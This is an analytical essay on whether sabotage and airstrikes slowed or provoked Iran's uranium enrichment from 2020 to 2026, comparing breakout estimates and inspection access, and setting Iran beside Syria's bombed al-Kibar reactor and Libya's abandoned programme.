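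But parliament had begun work on the bill before Fakhrizadeh was killed. Iran International's *Government, Parliament Dispute Way Forward Over Nuclear Program* reports that members first tabled it in early November, on the anniversary of the 1979 seizure of the American embassy, and gave it a higher priority after his death. The Arms Control Association's *Iran Passes Nuclear Law* says the killing "likely accelerated" it. In the IAEA's *Communication dated 29 January 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021), Iran names the American withdrawal and sanctions as the root cause and mentions the killing and the sabotage at Natanz as further grievances. Iran had a reason to emphasise sanctions, since it wanted other governments to lift them, but the date of the bill supports its account.

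The killing probably did more to weaken the law's opponents than to change anyone's mind about enrichment. President Hassan Rouhani opposed the law because he thought it would damage diplomacy just before Joe Biden took office. *Iran's Government Delays Implementation Of Law Ordering A Ramping Up* (Esfandiari, 2020) reports that the government was slow to carry out the law and that Salehi asked where the money would come from. The government soon gave way. The law took effect on 25 December, and on 4 January 2021 Iran began enriching to 20 percent at Fordow for the first time since 2013.

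### Natanz, April 2021

The next attack came during talks in Vienna on reviving the 2015 deal. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) and Crisis Group, a research organisation that tracks conflicts, recorded what Iran did over the following days.

| Date in April 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10th | Iran announces a new cascade of 164 IR-6s at Natanz. |
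| 11th | An explosion cuts the main and emergency power to the underground plant. |
| 13th | Iran tells the IAEA that it will enrich to 60 percent. It also promises to replace the damaged machines and add 1,000 better ones. |
| 14th | Inspectors find the preparations for 60 percent almost complete. |
| 17th | The IAEA confirms that production has begun in two cascades at the pilot plant, one of IR-4s and one of IR-6s. Iran declares a level of 55.3 percent. |
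| 18th | Iran changes how it uses the two cascades. |
| 20th | Iran takes a sample that it declares at 59.6 percent. |
| 22nd | Inspectors take samples that later show levels up to 63 percent. |

Iran had planned to feed uranium enriched up to 5 percent into the IR-6 cascade, draw off 60 percent uranium, and pass the leftovers to the IR-4 cascade to make 20 percent uranium. On the 17th it was instead feeding both cascades at once to make 60 percent. Iran later told the IAEA that it returned to the original plan the next day. Both methods skipped the usual step of making 20 percent uranium first. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (June 2021) suggests that Iran was probably learning lessons that would help it make weapons-grade uranium.

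Some people close to the matter told The Jerusalem Post that the announcement was empty propaganda to save face (*Did the Mossad 'shoot' and miss with Natanz sabotage?*). The IAEA's confirmation on the 17th proved them wrong.

The setback is harder to establish, because the early estimates measured different things. Jerenberg (2021), in *Heavy damage at Natanz, Iranian enrichment pushed back 9 months, reports say*, cites intelligence sources who said the attack would set Iran back at least nine months. Misztal and Ruhe (2021), in *Iran's Newest Nuclear Steps Won't Make Up for Delays Caused by Explosion*, a brief for the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, explain that nine months was the time needed to rebuild the plant. Iran could still enrich uranium for a bomb elsewhere, chiefly at Fordow. Misztal and Ruhe estimated that the attack had put 5,060 IR-1s out of action and raised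 Iran's breakout time by almost two months, from about one month to about three.

Using inspection data from late May, the Institute for Science and International Security estimated a smaller setback. About half the IR-1 cascades at Natanz appeared to be permanently lost, along with three IR-2m cascades, and the plant's output of low-enriched uranium had fallen by at least half. The institute estimated the shortest possible breakout time at 2.3 months, compared with 1.75 months without the attack. It described the difference as one month, but the two figures are only about two and a half weeks apart. By September the institute had cut its breakout estimate to one month. Less than five months after the explosion, Iran was therefore closer to a bomb's worth of uranium than it would have been in May without the attack. It might have been closer still in September if the attack had not happened.

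### Karaj, June 2021

On 23 June 2021 saboteurs hit a workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, that made rotor tubes and bellows, the most demanding parts of an advanced centrifuge. The explosion destroyed much of the stock of parts, according to a *New York Times* report relayed by Israel National News. An Iranian official denied serious damage and claimed that "whenever sabotage has happened, our strength has increased", as Crisis Group recorded. Iran had repaired the plant by late summer, so the attack stopped production for perhaps two or three months.

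Iran moved its centrifuge work out of Karaj only later. In January 2022 it told the IAEA that production there had stopped and that a new workshop at Isfahan would take over. A European diplomat said the new site was "better protected", according to The National's *Iran stops using nuclear site after attack, says UN watchdog* (2022). Rappler reported in April that Iran had then moved the machines from Karaj to Natanz, six weeks after setting up the Isfahan workshop. iNFOnews' *Iran confirms centrifuge workshop moved to underground site* quotes an Iranian spokesman saying that the attack had obliged Iran to tighten security. The Natanz workshop was due to start on 13 April 2022, according to Crisis Group.

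The attack did more lasting damage to monitoring than to production. It destroyed one of the IAEA's four cameras at Karaj and badly damaged another, and Iran then removed all four. The Arms Control Association's *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access* reports that Iran turned inspectors away once in September and twice in October, when the workshop had reportedly restarted. Iran let inspectors install new cameras in December but not see the recordings. So for several months Iran could make parts for its best centrifuges without outsiders knowing how many.

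Iran had reasons besides security for restricting inspectors, since access was one of its main bargaining tools. The December law had already ended the extra inspections in February, but the attack gave Iran an excuse to go further. Iran could also reasonably fear that inspection records would help Israel choose targets.

### Whether sabotage caused the escalation

Iran's expansion began a year before the first explosion at Natanz, so sabotage did not start it. Iran also did not enrich more after every attack. After the July 2020 explosion, its output of low-enriched uranium fell from 533 kilograms over the summer to 338 in the autumn. The Arms Control Association thought Iran was trying not to obstruct an American return to the deal. Iran called the explosion sabotage and probably lost more time to it than to any other attack, yet it began digging into a mountain and otherwise waited, presumably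 for the American election.

The events of April 2021 are much better evidence that sabotage provoked Iran to escalate. Two days after the explosion, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, and its envoy to the IAEA presented this as a response, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran begins enriching uranium to 60%*. It is hard to believe that the timing was a coincidence. But Iran also wanted sanctions relief from the Vienna talks, and the attack had weakened its position there. Misztal and Ruhe read the announcement as an attempt to regain leverage and save face at home. This is consistent with the envoy's explanation, since replacing lost leverage was also a response to the attack. The December law had already required the Atomic Energy Organization to meet any domestic demand for uranium enriched above 20 percent, so the step had a legal basis before the attack. The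 attack probably determined when Iran took the step, and may have determined whether Iran took it at all.

Misztal and Ruhe make the best case for the opposing view, that sabotage offset growth already under way. They estimated that the expansion Iran announced on 10 April would have cut its breakout time to one month, from three in late 2020, and that the attack returned it to about three months. They thought that enriching to 60 percent didn't shorten this estimate, because Iran didn't have enough 20 percent uranium to make a bomb's worth and the pilot plant would have needed nine months to produce that much. In an interview for JNS's *Natanz blast 'likely took 5,000 centrifuges offline'*, Ruhe said the time gained through sabotage was much greater than the benefit of the new enrichment level.

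That was right in April 2021 and for some time afterwards. By 30 August Iran had made only 10 kilograms of near-60 percent uranium, and the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that one explosive required 40. At the rate of production since May, making the rest would have taken another 13 months. But Iran kept producing it, and the stock that Misztal and Ruhe had expected to be small and symbolic reached 440.9 kilograms by June 2025. The delay to breakout, by contrast, had disappeared within months.

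By late 2021, American officials were warning Israel that the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites "may be tactically satisfying, but they are ultimately counterproductive", according to a *New York Times* report relayed in TRT World's *US warns Israel against 'counterproductive' attacks on Iran nuclear sites* (2021). They said Iran soon had its plants working again, often with newer and faster machines. One senior official called this "Tehran's Build Back Better plan", after Biden's domestic programme. Israeli officials dismissed the warning and said they had no intention of stopping.

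The Americans had an interest in this argument, since the Vienna talks were about to resume and another explosion could disrupt them. They were also only partly right about the newer machines. Iran did replace old types with better ones, but far more slowly than planned, because it had lost its assembly hall. The Israelis could add that moving a programme underground does not make it safe from spies. Misztal told JNS that agents had exposed Iran's hidden sites before and that nobody could predict whether the attackers or the defenders would run out of options first.

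Some of these attacks are easier to defend than others. After losing the assembly hall, Iran kept installing advanced centrifuges, but for well over a year it could not install as many as it had planned, and a faster build-up would have been dangerous in itself. The attack on Natanz in April 2021 is much harder to defend. It delayed Iran by between two and a half weeks and two months, and it prompted Iran to start enriching uranium almost to the level needed for a bomb. Iran might have taken that step eventually, but Rouhani's government had resisted the December law and still wanted a deal, and the attack made it much harder for the government to hold back.

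## What slows rebuilding after heavy bombing: Iran in 2025 and 2026

Sabotage between 2010 and 2021 damaged one plant or workshop at a time, and Iran recovered with machines, parts and engineers from the rest of its programme. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed nearly the whole enrichment industry within 12 days. On 27 October 2026, sixteen months later, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council that his agency had not seen Iran repair any of the damaged facilities, according to Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). This is the best recent evidence that an attacked state may not rebuild quickly. The evidence is limited, though, because Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since the attack, and nobody outside the country can account for its most valuable uranium.

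### What the bombs destroyed and what they missed

Israel began its attack on 13 June 2025 by bombing Natanz and killing more than a dozen leading nuclear scientists (Davenport, 2025, *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*). Over the following days it hit several buildings at Isfahan, where Iran converted uranium from one chemical form to another. Israel had no bomb that could reach Fordow.

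On 21 June 2025, US B-2 bombers dropped 12 of the country's largest conventional bombs on Fordow. Each weighs 30,000 pounds (13.6 tonnes) and can reportedly penetrate 60 metres of ground before it explodes. Fordow's halls were reportedly at least 80 metres down, so the crews aimed at the ventilation shafts. According to CSIS, they dropped the bombs in pairs, with the second falling into the first's crater, to send the blast down into the centrifuge hall. The B-2s also dropped two bombs on the underground halls at Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan.

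The strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, according to an Institute for Science and International Security count reported in Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). A bomb could break a centrifuge without hitting it. The White House's *Experts Agree* (2025) quotes Grossi as saying that the vibrations alone would have wrecked the rotors.

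Iran also lost the plants that supplied and supported the centrifuges. *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, by Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, listed the damage from satellite images five months after the attack. At Natanz the bombs destroyed the pilot plant where Iran first made 60 percent uranium, along with the site's main power supply and backup generators. At Isfahan they destroyed the plant that made the uranium gas for centrifuges and the building where Iran could turn enriched uranium into metal. The workshop at Karaj, which Iran had repaired after the 2021 attack, was in ruins again.

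The most important material to survive the bombing was the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports the institute's estimate that 265 to 287 kilograms are at Isfahan, perhaps as much as 80 at Fordow, and the rest at Natanz. Even the lower Isfahan figure would be enough for five weapons after further enrichment. Iran keeps most of the material as gas in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, so workers who could get into the tunnels could carry it out without heavy equipment. Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly told senators that American bombs could not destroy the deepest parts of Isfahan. Vice President JD Vance said the aim was to bury the uranium.

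Iran had also built an unknown number of centrifuges that it never installed, and it had unfinished tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain, which nobody bombed. On 12 June, it told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit on the 13th, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but the bombing began that day.

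### Estimates of different things

Within two weeks of the American strikes, officials had offered estimates ranging from a few months to many years.

| Estimate from | Date in 2025 | Length | What it appears to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency | Leaked in late June | "Maybe a few months" | Delay to the programme as a whole |
| CIA | 25 June | Years | Time to rebuild the destroyed facilities |
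| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | 25 June | "Many years" | Delay to Iran's ability to develop nuclear weapons |
| Grossi, for the IAEA | 29 June | "A matter of months" | Time to get a few cascades enriching again |
| Pentagon | 2 July | One to two years | Delay to "their program", with no goal stated |

Several of these estimates can be true at once. Grossi was talking about "a few cascades" (Michigan Public, 2025), while the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, was talking about whole facilities (*Statement from Director John Ratcliffe about Intelligence on Iran's Nuclear Program*, 2025). Iran might restart a few hundred machines within months and still need years to restore Natanz.

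Those few hundred machines would matter because the Arms Control Association estimates that Iran could enrich enough uranium for one weapon within weeks if it recovered its stock and had about 100 advanced centrifuges. The IR-6 output figures used earlier for Iran's 60 percent stock give about six weeks. A hundred machines is less than 0.5 percent of the number the strikes knocked out.

According to Kyiv Independent's *CIA says US strikes dealt years-long blow to Iran’s nuclear program*, Ratcliffe also justified the CIA's long estimate by telling lawmakers that Iran had lost its only plant for converting uranium to metal and would need years to recover. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said Iran could not make a weapon without one. A bomb does need uranium metal, but only some tens of kilograms, and Iraq's scientists planned in 1990 to cast the metal for theirs in 250-gram batches. Iran could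 therefore probably manage with a much smaller plant than the one it lost, though its engineers would still have to make it work.

Israel's *Statement by the Prime Minister's Office* (2025) said the achievement could last indefinitely "if Iran does not get access to nuclear material". Iran already had the material, but Ratcliffe thought most of it was under rubble at Isfahan and Fordow. Israel's estimate therefore depended on how well rubble and surveillance would keep Iranian workers away from the material.

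Some of the disagreement was about facts. Officials told CNN that the centrifuges were largely intact, whereas Grossi thought the bombs had destroyed them. The IAEA later found signs of direct hits on the underground halls at Natanz, which supports Grossi's view. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Facilities* notes that the Defense Intelligence Agency had low confidence in its estimate. But the agency is part of the Defense Department, whose spokesman soon afterwards said the setback was "probably closer to two years", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran nuclear program degraded by up to two years*. President Donald Trump had by then declared the programme obliterated, which gave his officials a reason to prefer the longer figures.

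An estimate published almost a year later is the most useful because it gives the time Iran would need to reach the same goal before and after the attack. Slattery, Landay and Banco reported for Reuters in May 2026 that American intelligence agencies had expected Iran to need three to six months to build a bomb before June 2025, and nine months to a year afterwards. The setback was about six months, or anywhere from three to nine given the width of the ranges. These are estimates of how quickly Iran could build a bomb if it tried, and the same agencies believe that it stopped designing a warhead in 2003.

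Losing almost every working centrifuge added perhaps half a year to Iran's shortest route to one bomb. It did far more damage to Iran's industrial-scale enrichment, which would take years to restore. Whether people call the strikes a triumph or a failure usually depends on whether they are judging the damage to industrial enrichment or the delay to a bomb.

### Iran fortified more than it repaired

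In November 2025 Albright and colleagues found that Iran had made "minimal progress" in rebuilding. At Natanz, workers had filled and capped the hole made by American bombs but had repaired no buildings. They had also scattered at least 19 large cooling units around the site, probably so that one strike could not destroy them all. The underground plant needs those units to operate, so it could not have been running. At Fordow, crews built roads to the craters and brought in a crane, then filled the craters with soil and removed the crane. Iran had not cleared the rubble at Karaj or the Isfahan conversion plant.

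The tunnels at Isfahan were an exception. Iran reopened the northern entrance and built two thick barriers in front of it so that a cruise missile could not fly straight in. Vehicles had to curve around them. Albright and colleagues thought this made the tunnels the most likely place for something very valuable, either the uranium or the new enrichment plant.

Iran also did more at military sites linked to weapons design. It cleaned up at least three of them, perhaps to salvage equipment for rebuilding or to remove evidence. Taleghan 2, a site in the Parchin military complex, was destroyed in an attack in autumn 2024, but Iran had since almost finished a new building there. The building held a large cylindrical chamber that may be meant to contain test explosions. Iran could evidently put up a specialised building in about a year if it made one a priority.

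The signs were less clear early in 2026. The Institute for Science and International Security's *New Activity at the Esfahan Nuclear Site* (2026) reported a new roof on a bombed building that had been linked to centrifuge production. The building next to it was still in ruins, with a path cleared through the middle. A new roof can be the start of a repair, but it also keeps satellites from seeing whether any work is going on inside. In February the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic at the tunnel where Iran had stored its highly enriched uranium, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. CFJC Today's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reported that the agency could not verify whether Iran had stopped all enrichment.

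Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, gave two descriptions of this period on consecutive days in March. She wrote in her testimony that there had been "no efforts since then to try to rebuild their enrichment capability" (quoted in China Daily, 2026). She left that passage out when she spoke to the Senate Intelligence Committee, citing a lack of time, according to Semafor's *Gabbard’s standing intact amid mixed signals on Iran*. She told the committee that Iran had been "trying to recover from the severe damage to its nuclear infrastructure" (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*). She also said that Iran still intended to rebuild its enrichment programme (Al-Monitor, 2026, *Gabbard*).

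The two descriptions are compatible if recovering means clearing tunnels and protecting equipment. But politics may have affected both. The United States had gone to war with Iran again less than three weeks earlier, and Trump had justified the attack by calling Iran an imminent threat. The written passage weakened that justification but supported his claim to have obliterated the programme in 2025. The written passage is also more specific, and it matches the satellite images.

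### The war that began in February 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Trump named the nuclear programme as a main reason, but American aircraft mostly bombed conventional forces, military industry and the country's leadership. Israel attacked nuclear sites more, including a uranium-processing facility in late March. Strikes also hit the entrances to the underground halls at Natanz. Analysts told Ynet this may have been an attempt to seal off the plant and any uranium inside.

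After two months of war and a truce on 7 April, American intelligence still thought Iran would need nine months to a year to build a bomb. Slattery and colleagues say this was because the Americans had concentrated on other targets and had few important nuclear targets left that they could destroy easily and safely. Eric Brewer, who used to lead American intelligence assessments of Iran's nuclear programme, said the uranium was probably too deep for American bombs. Officials considered sending soldiers into the Isfahan tunnels to fetch it.

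The Institute for Science and International Security judged the damage to be more serious. *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) describes the institute's finding that the war had severely damaged weapons-related sites and killed people central to the work. Albright, who runs the institute, told Reuters that the killings had made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended. The institute could be right even though the official estimate of how soon Iran could finish a bomb did not change, because that estimate may not reflect a greater chance that the bomb fails.

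By late July American strikes on Iran were escalating again, and Trump was threatening to bomb Pickaxe Mountain. In August the physicist James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment said Iran could probably build a nuclear bomb in less than a year, and perhaps "substantially less". More than a year after the June 2025 strikes, outside and official estimates were close to what they had been in summer 2025, with no clear sign that Iran had shortened the time it needed or that a second war had lengthened it.

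Iran's missile industry recovered much faster. Ratcliffe told senators in March that Iran had rebuilt its missile arsenal after June 2025 at an "alarming" rate, faster than the United States could make interceptors. In July, The Jerusalem Post relayed a similar report about missile bases hit in the 2026 war (*Iran reportedly fixing sites bombed by US, Israel faster than anticipated*). By October, Western officials were telling Bloomberg that Iran had also rebuilt missile and drone factories (Ben Ari, 2026, *Iran rebuilds missile and drone factories, replenishes arsenal despite US-Israeli strikes*). The White House disputed this, and Russia was reportedly supplying some of the missiles. Even so, Iran seems to have kept enough workers, money and will to rebuild at least some of what was bombed.

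### Pickaxe Mountain and the missing enrichment plant

The main nuclear construction was at Pickaxe Mountain, the underground site that Iran began after saboteurs destroyed its assembly hall in 2020. CSIS compared six years of satellite radar images, in which hard surfaces such as roads and walls show up more strongly than open desert. After a relatively quiet period from April 2024, the radar showed more activity on the site's roads in 2026 than in any earlier year. This was because builders had paved roads, strengthened the tunnel entrances with concrete and removed heaps of excavated rock, as ordinary photographs from July and August showed. CSIS infers that they had largely finished digging and were probably fitting out the interior.

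Iran seems to have designed the site with another attack in mind. The entrances bend in a U, which keeps missiles from flying down the tunnels and weakens the shock wave from an explosion outside. Some analysts estimate from the volume of excavated rock that the halls are 80 to 100 metres down, beyond the reach of the largest American bomb. That estimate is uncertain, because a level tunnel produces as much rock as a descending one. The Americans damaged Fordow through its ventilation shafts, but they may not be able to do the same here. CSIS suggests the Pentagon might prefer to collapse the entrances, as it tried to do at Isfahan.

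The site is probably not enriching uranium yet. CSIS saw construction vehicles but no sign of other traffic or tighter internal security. Construction continued at a high rate in June, even after Iran had promised Washington to keep its programme as it was.

Israeli intelligence concluded that Iran had moved thousands of centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain in autumn 2025, according to Norman, Peled and Ward (2026), in *Israel Believes Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain*. Yeung (2026), in *What is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran’s secretive facility*, adds that Israel thinks part of the enriched uranium is there too. CSIS could neither confirm nor refute the centrifuge claim. Israel reportedly passed its information to the Americans shortly before Trump threatened to bomb the site, and it had an obvious interest in persuading him. But the claim is plausible, since Iran had centrifuges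 in storage that inspectors had never counted. Moving them into a tunnel would not rebuild a plant, because Iran would still have to connect them into cascades and supply them with power and cooling. If Iran does have thousands, however, it has many times more than it needs to enrich its existing uranium stock for weapons.

In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it did not know the exact location of the plant that Iran declared on the eve of the 2025 attack, or whether the plant contained nuclear material. Diplomats told Reuters they thought it was in the Isfahan tunnels. On 19 November, Grossi told the agency's board that inspectors had visited only one site in the previous quarter, the undamaged power station at Bushehr (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Under its guidelines, the agency should check highly enriched uranium every month,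 but it has not been able to check Iran's since June 2025.

Within days of the first strikes, Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA until Iran received guarantees for the safety of its nuclear sites and scientists. The attackers had destroyed most of the plants that inspectors used to visit, but as a result they also lost track of the most important nuclear material.

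### Why restoring the industry is slow

To enrich uranium on a large scale, Iran has to turn natural uranium into gas, make precision parts, assemble them into centrifuges, and run the machines in halls with reliable power and cooling. When saboteurs hit Karaj in 2021, Iran could move the work done there to Isfahan and Natanz. In 2025, bombs struck all three places. Engineers who wanted to rebuild one plant could no longer rely on another to supply it, and the unfinished halls at Pickaxe Mountain were among the few places left where they could start again.

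Iran also cannot make everything it needs. A state can start building a new hall at once, but it may wait a long time for a foreign valve or vacuum pump. Albright and colleagues note that the Isfahan conversion plant depended heavily on imported equipment that sanctions now cover. The UN restored its own sanctions in 2025, which made smuggling such goods harder.

The effect of losing scientists is harder to predict. Albright told Slattery and colleagues that attacks can destroy practical know-how, though they cannot erase knowledge. Drawings and test results can survive on a computer, but the judgement of someone who has made a difficult device work is harder to replace, particularly if Israel kills the successor too. But Iran has been training centrifuge engineers for decades, so the killings probably did more harm to the small group that understood weapons design than to the much larger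 enrichment workforce.

Iran also risks losing whatever it repairs to another strike. Satellites monitor the known sites continuously, and American and Israeli attacks have crippled Iran's air defences. Rubio argues that the damage to air defences alone reduces the nuclear threat, because Iran could not protect its sites while rushing to build a bomb.

Most of these obstacles matter less to a state that wants only a few bombs. Iran's 60 percent uranium is already a gas, so Iran does not need the conversion plant to enrich it further. It may not have to make new centrifuges either, if enough of the stored ones survived. It would need a small hidden cascade, a way to make uranium metal, and people who could design a weapon. Nobody outside Iran can say how many of these it has.

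### Deterred, unable or hiding it

Nobody has seen Iran rebuild its enrichment plants. It may fear another attack, lack the means, or be rebuilding in secret.

A shortage of equipment and specialists probably explains why Iran could not build a new industry elsewhere within a year, but it cannot be the only reason Iran was slow to rebuild the bombed sites. Iran needs no foreign equipment to clear rubble, yet it left the ruins at Karaj and Isfahan almost untouched for at least five months while its crews were pouring concrete at Pickaxe Mountain. In August 2026, satellite images still showed no clear sign that it was rebuilding its above-ground centrifuge factories. If Iran had wanted those sites back and was only waiting for parts, it would presumably have started by clearing the ground.

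Fear of another strike fits the evidence better, although Iran did rebuild its missile factories, which the attackers had also bombed. This may be because a missile factory is useful sooner than an enrichment plant. It can produce weapons within months, and Iran was expecting to need them, so it was worth rebuilding even if Israel might bomb it again. A large enrichment plant takes years to build and equip, and until then Iran would have only an expensive target. The threat of repeated attack discourages slow projects more than quick ones. It also discourages work in the open more than work under a mountain, which would explain why Iran has abandoned some sites while fortifying others.

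Iran may also have had diplomatic reasons to hold back. It was negotiating with Washington for part of this time, and the buried uranium gave it leverage whether or not any centrifuges were running. Ratcliffe said that Iran had not planned to give up the uranium in the talks before the war.

The case that Iran is secretly rebuilding rests mostly on how little outsiders can see. Satellite images can show that a roof or a power line is still unrepaired, but not what is happening in a tunnel. A hundred centrifuges would need little space and power, and Iran has several underground sites that inspectors have not entered since the bombing, or ever. American intelligence agencies also have other sources, and as of March 2026 they had seen no effort to restore enrichment. They and the Israelis have penetrated Iran's programme deeply enough to learn where its scientists lived. But the coalition that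 bombed Iraq in 1991 had also been watching closely, and it missed Iraq's main centrifuge site.

Iran has most likely given up repairing exposed plants for now and is slowly preparing protected ones. It probably could not have restored its old capacity by the end of 2026 even without the threat of attack. A small secret plant is less likely, but it is the hardest possibility to rule out with the available evidence.

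Iran responded very differently in April 2021, when it began enriching uranium to 60 percent within days of the explosion at Natanz. It still had a working pilot plant then, and the attackers were not openly threatening to bomb whatever it did next. A heavy attack, backed by a credible threat to repeat it, has so far kept Iran from visibly restoring its enrichment industry. But the threat has to continue, and by late 2026 it had already involved the United States in a second war.

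## Why some programmes were never rebuilt: Syria, Libya and the wider record

Iran may restore its enrichment plants, since it still has many of the engineers who built them. Syria never replaced the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, although nobody had bombed it.

### The reactor at al-Kibar

Syria's reactor was a much more obvious bomb project than Osirak. Syria began building it in secret in about 2001, in a desert canyon near the Euphrates. The design closely followed North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, which produces plutonium. Reactors of this type run on natural uranium, so Syria did not have to enrich any. NTI's *Al-Kibar (Nuclear)* puts the likely output at one or two weapons' worth of plutonium a year. No power lines led away from the building, and Syria had not told the IAEA that it existed.

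Israeli aircraft destroyed Syria's suspected reactor on 6 September 2007. In the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), American intelligence officials said that Syria had finished the visible construction a month earlier and probably needed only weeks or months of testing. They had high confidence that the building was a reactor and medium confidence, which rose after the strike, that North Koreans had helped build it. They had low confidence that it was for weapons, because they hadn't found a plant for separating plutonium from the used fuel.

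Syria did not try to repair the reactor. Workers covered the ruins with tarpaulins, removed equipment, and blew up what was left on 10 October. By the end of the month they had buried the site. Syria also connected the pumps that would have cooled the reactor to a civilian water-treatment plant, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011). Syria's atomic energy commission had been buying large quantities of barite, a mineral that makes concrete better at blocking radiation, but cancelled the remaining deliveries after the strike. Syria may have done some of this to mislead inspectors, but it would presumably still have wanted the barite if it had been planning a second reactor.

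Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found particles of processed natural uranium. Syria said the particles came from Israeli missiles. In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor, and its board then reported Syria to the UN Security Council.

The agency learned much more after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. In July 2026 the new government told it about an undeclared store of nuclear material. Grossi said inspectors had to "tear down walls" to reach it, according to Liechtenstein's *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026). They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. Murphy's *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (2026) reports that 55 tonnes of it was in fuel rods and that Syria had made the reactor's fuel domestically. Syria also intended to use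 another site for "planned reprocessing activities", meaning the separation of plutonium, according to Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). In September the IAEA's board declared that Syria was no longer in breach of its obligations.

Israel had therefore destroyed the reactor but not its fuel. Amos Yadlin, who ran Israeli military intelligence at the time, says this was deliberate, because any uranium would lose its value once the reactor was gone (Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026)). Material that survives an attack speeds up a rebuild only if the remaining steps are easy. Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium needs only a small cascade to become weapons grade, whereas Syria's fuel rods needed a new reactor and then a plant to extract the plutonium.

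### Why no second reactor followed

Syria depended on a single supplier, North Korea. The American officials said that no other country had built this type of reactor in the previous 35 years. A former director of Syria's military research centre, quoted by Al Majalla, said that North Korea supplied the design and the most important know-how, while Syria provided the land, the guards and the infrastructure. North Korea sent a delegation soon after the strike, and its advisers probably helped to assess the damage. But in April 2008 Washington published its evidence, partly to press North Korea to admit what it had sold, and a second sale would have been much harder to conceal.

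Assad also had good reason to think Israel would find another reactor. Israeli agents had reportedly copied photographs of the inside of the building from a computer belonging to the head of Syria's atomic energy commission. On 1 August 2008 Israeli commandos killed Mohammed Suleiman, the general said to have run the project. A reactor of this size needs a large building and a steady supply of cooling water, so Syria couldn't have hidden another one as easily as Iran can hide a few centrifuges.

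Syria had few specialists of its own and had relied on North Koreans to fill the gap. Its 2008 argument to the IAEA, that the shortage proved the building could not have been a reactor, ignored their help. Without them, the shortage made rebuilding harder. Secrecy may have made the problem worse. Syrian staff worked on separate tasks and did not know how these fitted together, so few people would have been able to take over after Suleiman's death.

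The civil war that began in 2011 explains why Syria didn't return to the project afterwards, but not why it hadn't started rebuilding in the three and a half years before the war. The first reactor took about six years to build, so if Syria had started again in 2008, a second would have been about half finished when the war broke out. The new government and the IAEA have reported no sign of one.

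Some reports claimed that Assad was trying again, including Follath (2015), which cited new intelligence that he was still seeking a bomb, possibly with help from North Korea and Iran. The undeclared facilities that the IAEA confirmed in 2026 were the bombed reactor, the fuel plant and the fuel store. Nobody has established when Syria made the fuel rods, so some work may have continued after 2007. *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (Zappei and Colborne, 2026) quotes the Institute for Science and International Security as saying that much information about the reprocessing plans and North Korea's role is still missing.

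### Libya sold a programme that did not work

Libya is an example of how a nuclear programme can end when a state has bought most of it abroad and has something to gain by giving it up. Nobody attacked the programme, so the case isn't evidence of how a state responds to an attack.

Libya tried for three decades to acquire the technology to enrich uranium. In 1973 it tried to buy 20 electromagnetic separators from a French company, but the French government blocked the sale, according to NTI's *Libya Nuclear Overview*. A foreign expert then spent years trying to develop centrifuges in Libya and left in 1992 without a working machine. Meanwhile, Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani scientist who ran a black market in nuclear equipment, had offered to sell Libya centrifuges in 1984. Libya decided it had neither the people nor the money, but it returned to Khan's network five years later and made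 a deal in 1991, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Details told of Libya's nuclear bid*.

The network began delivering centrifuges in 1997 and a more advanced model in 2000. Libya ordered 10,000 of the advanced machines and obtained designs for a nuclear weapon, according to a Reuters report in Business Recorder. Yet it never enriched any uranium. The arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis told the Los Angeles Times that the Libyans "weren't able to even get the centrifuges that they bought working."

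In October 2003 Italian authorities seized centrifuge parts from a ship on its way to Libya. The Arms Control Association reports that they missed a container of advanced parts on the same ship. On 19 December Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, limit the range of its missiles and admit inspectors. Britain and the United States removed the remaining nuclear equipment in 2004. The United States lifted most of its economic sanctions that year and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

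George W. Bush's administration credited the seizure with contributing to Libya's decision, and the administration's supporters also pointed to the invasion of Iraq. But Libya had approached Britain about a deal in March 2003, seven months before the seizure, so the seizure can at most have hurried an agreement already under discussion. The approach came just before the invasion of Iraq, which fits the view that Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's leader, feared being next. Libya had also been trying to repair its relations with the West since the late 1990s, which fits the view that he wanted an end to sanctions.

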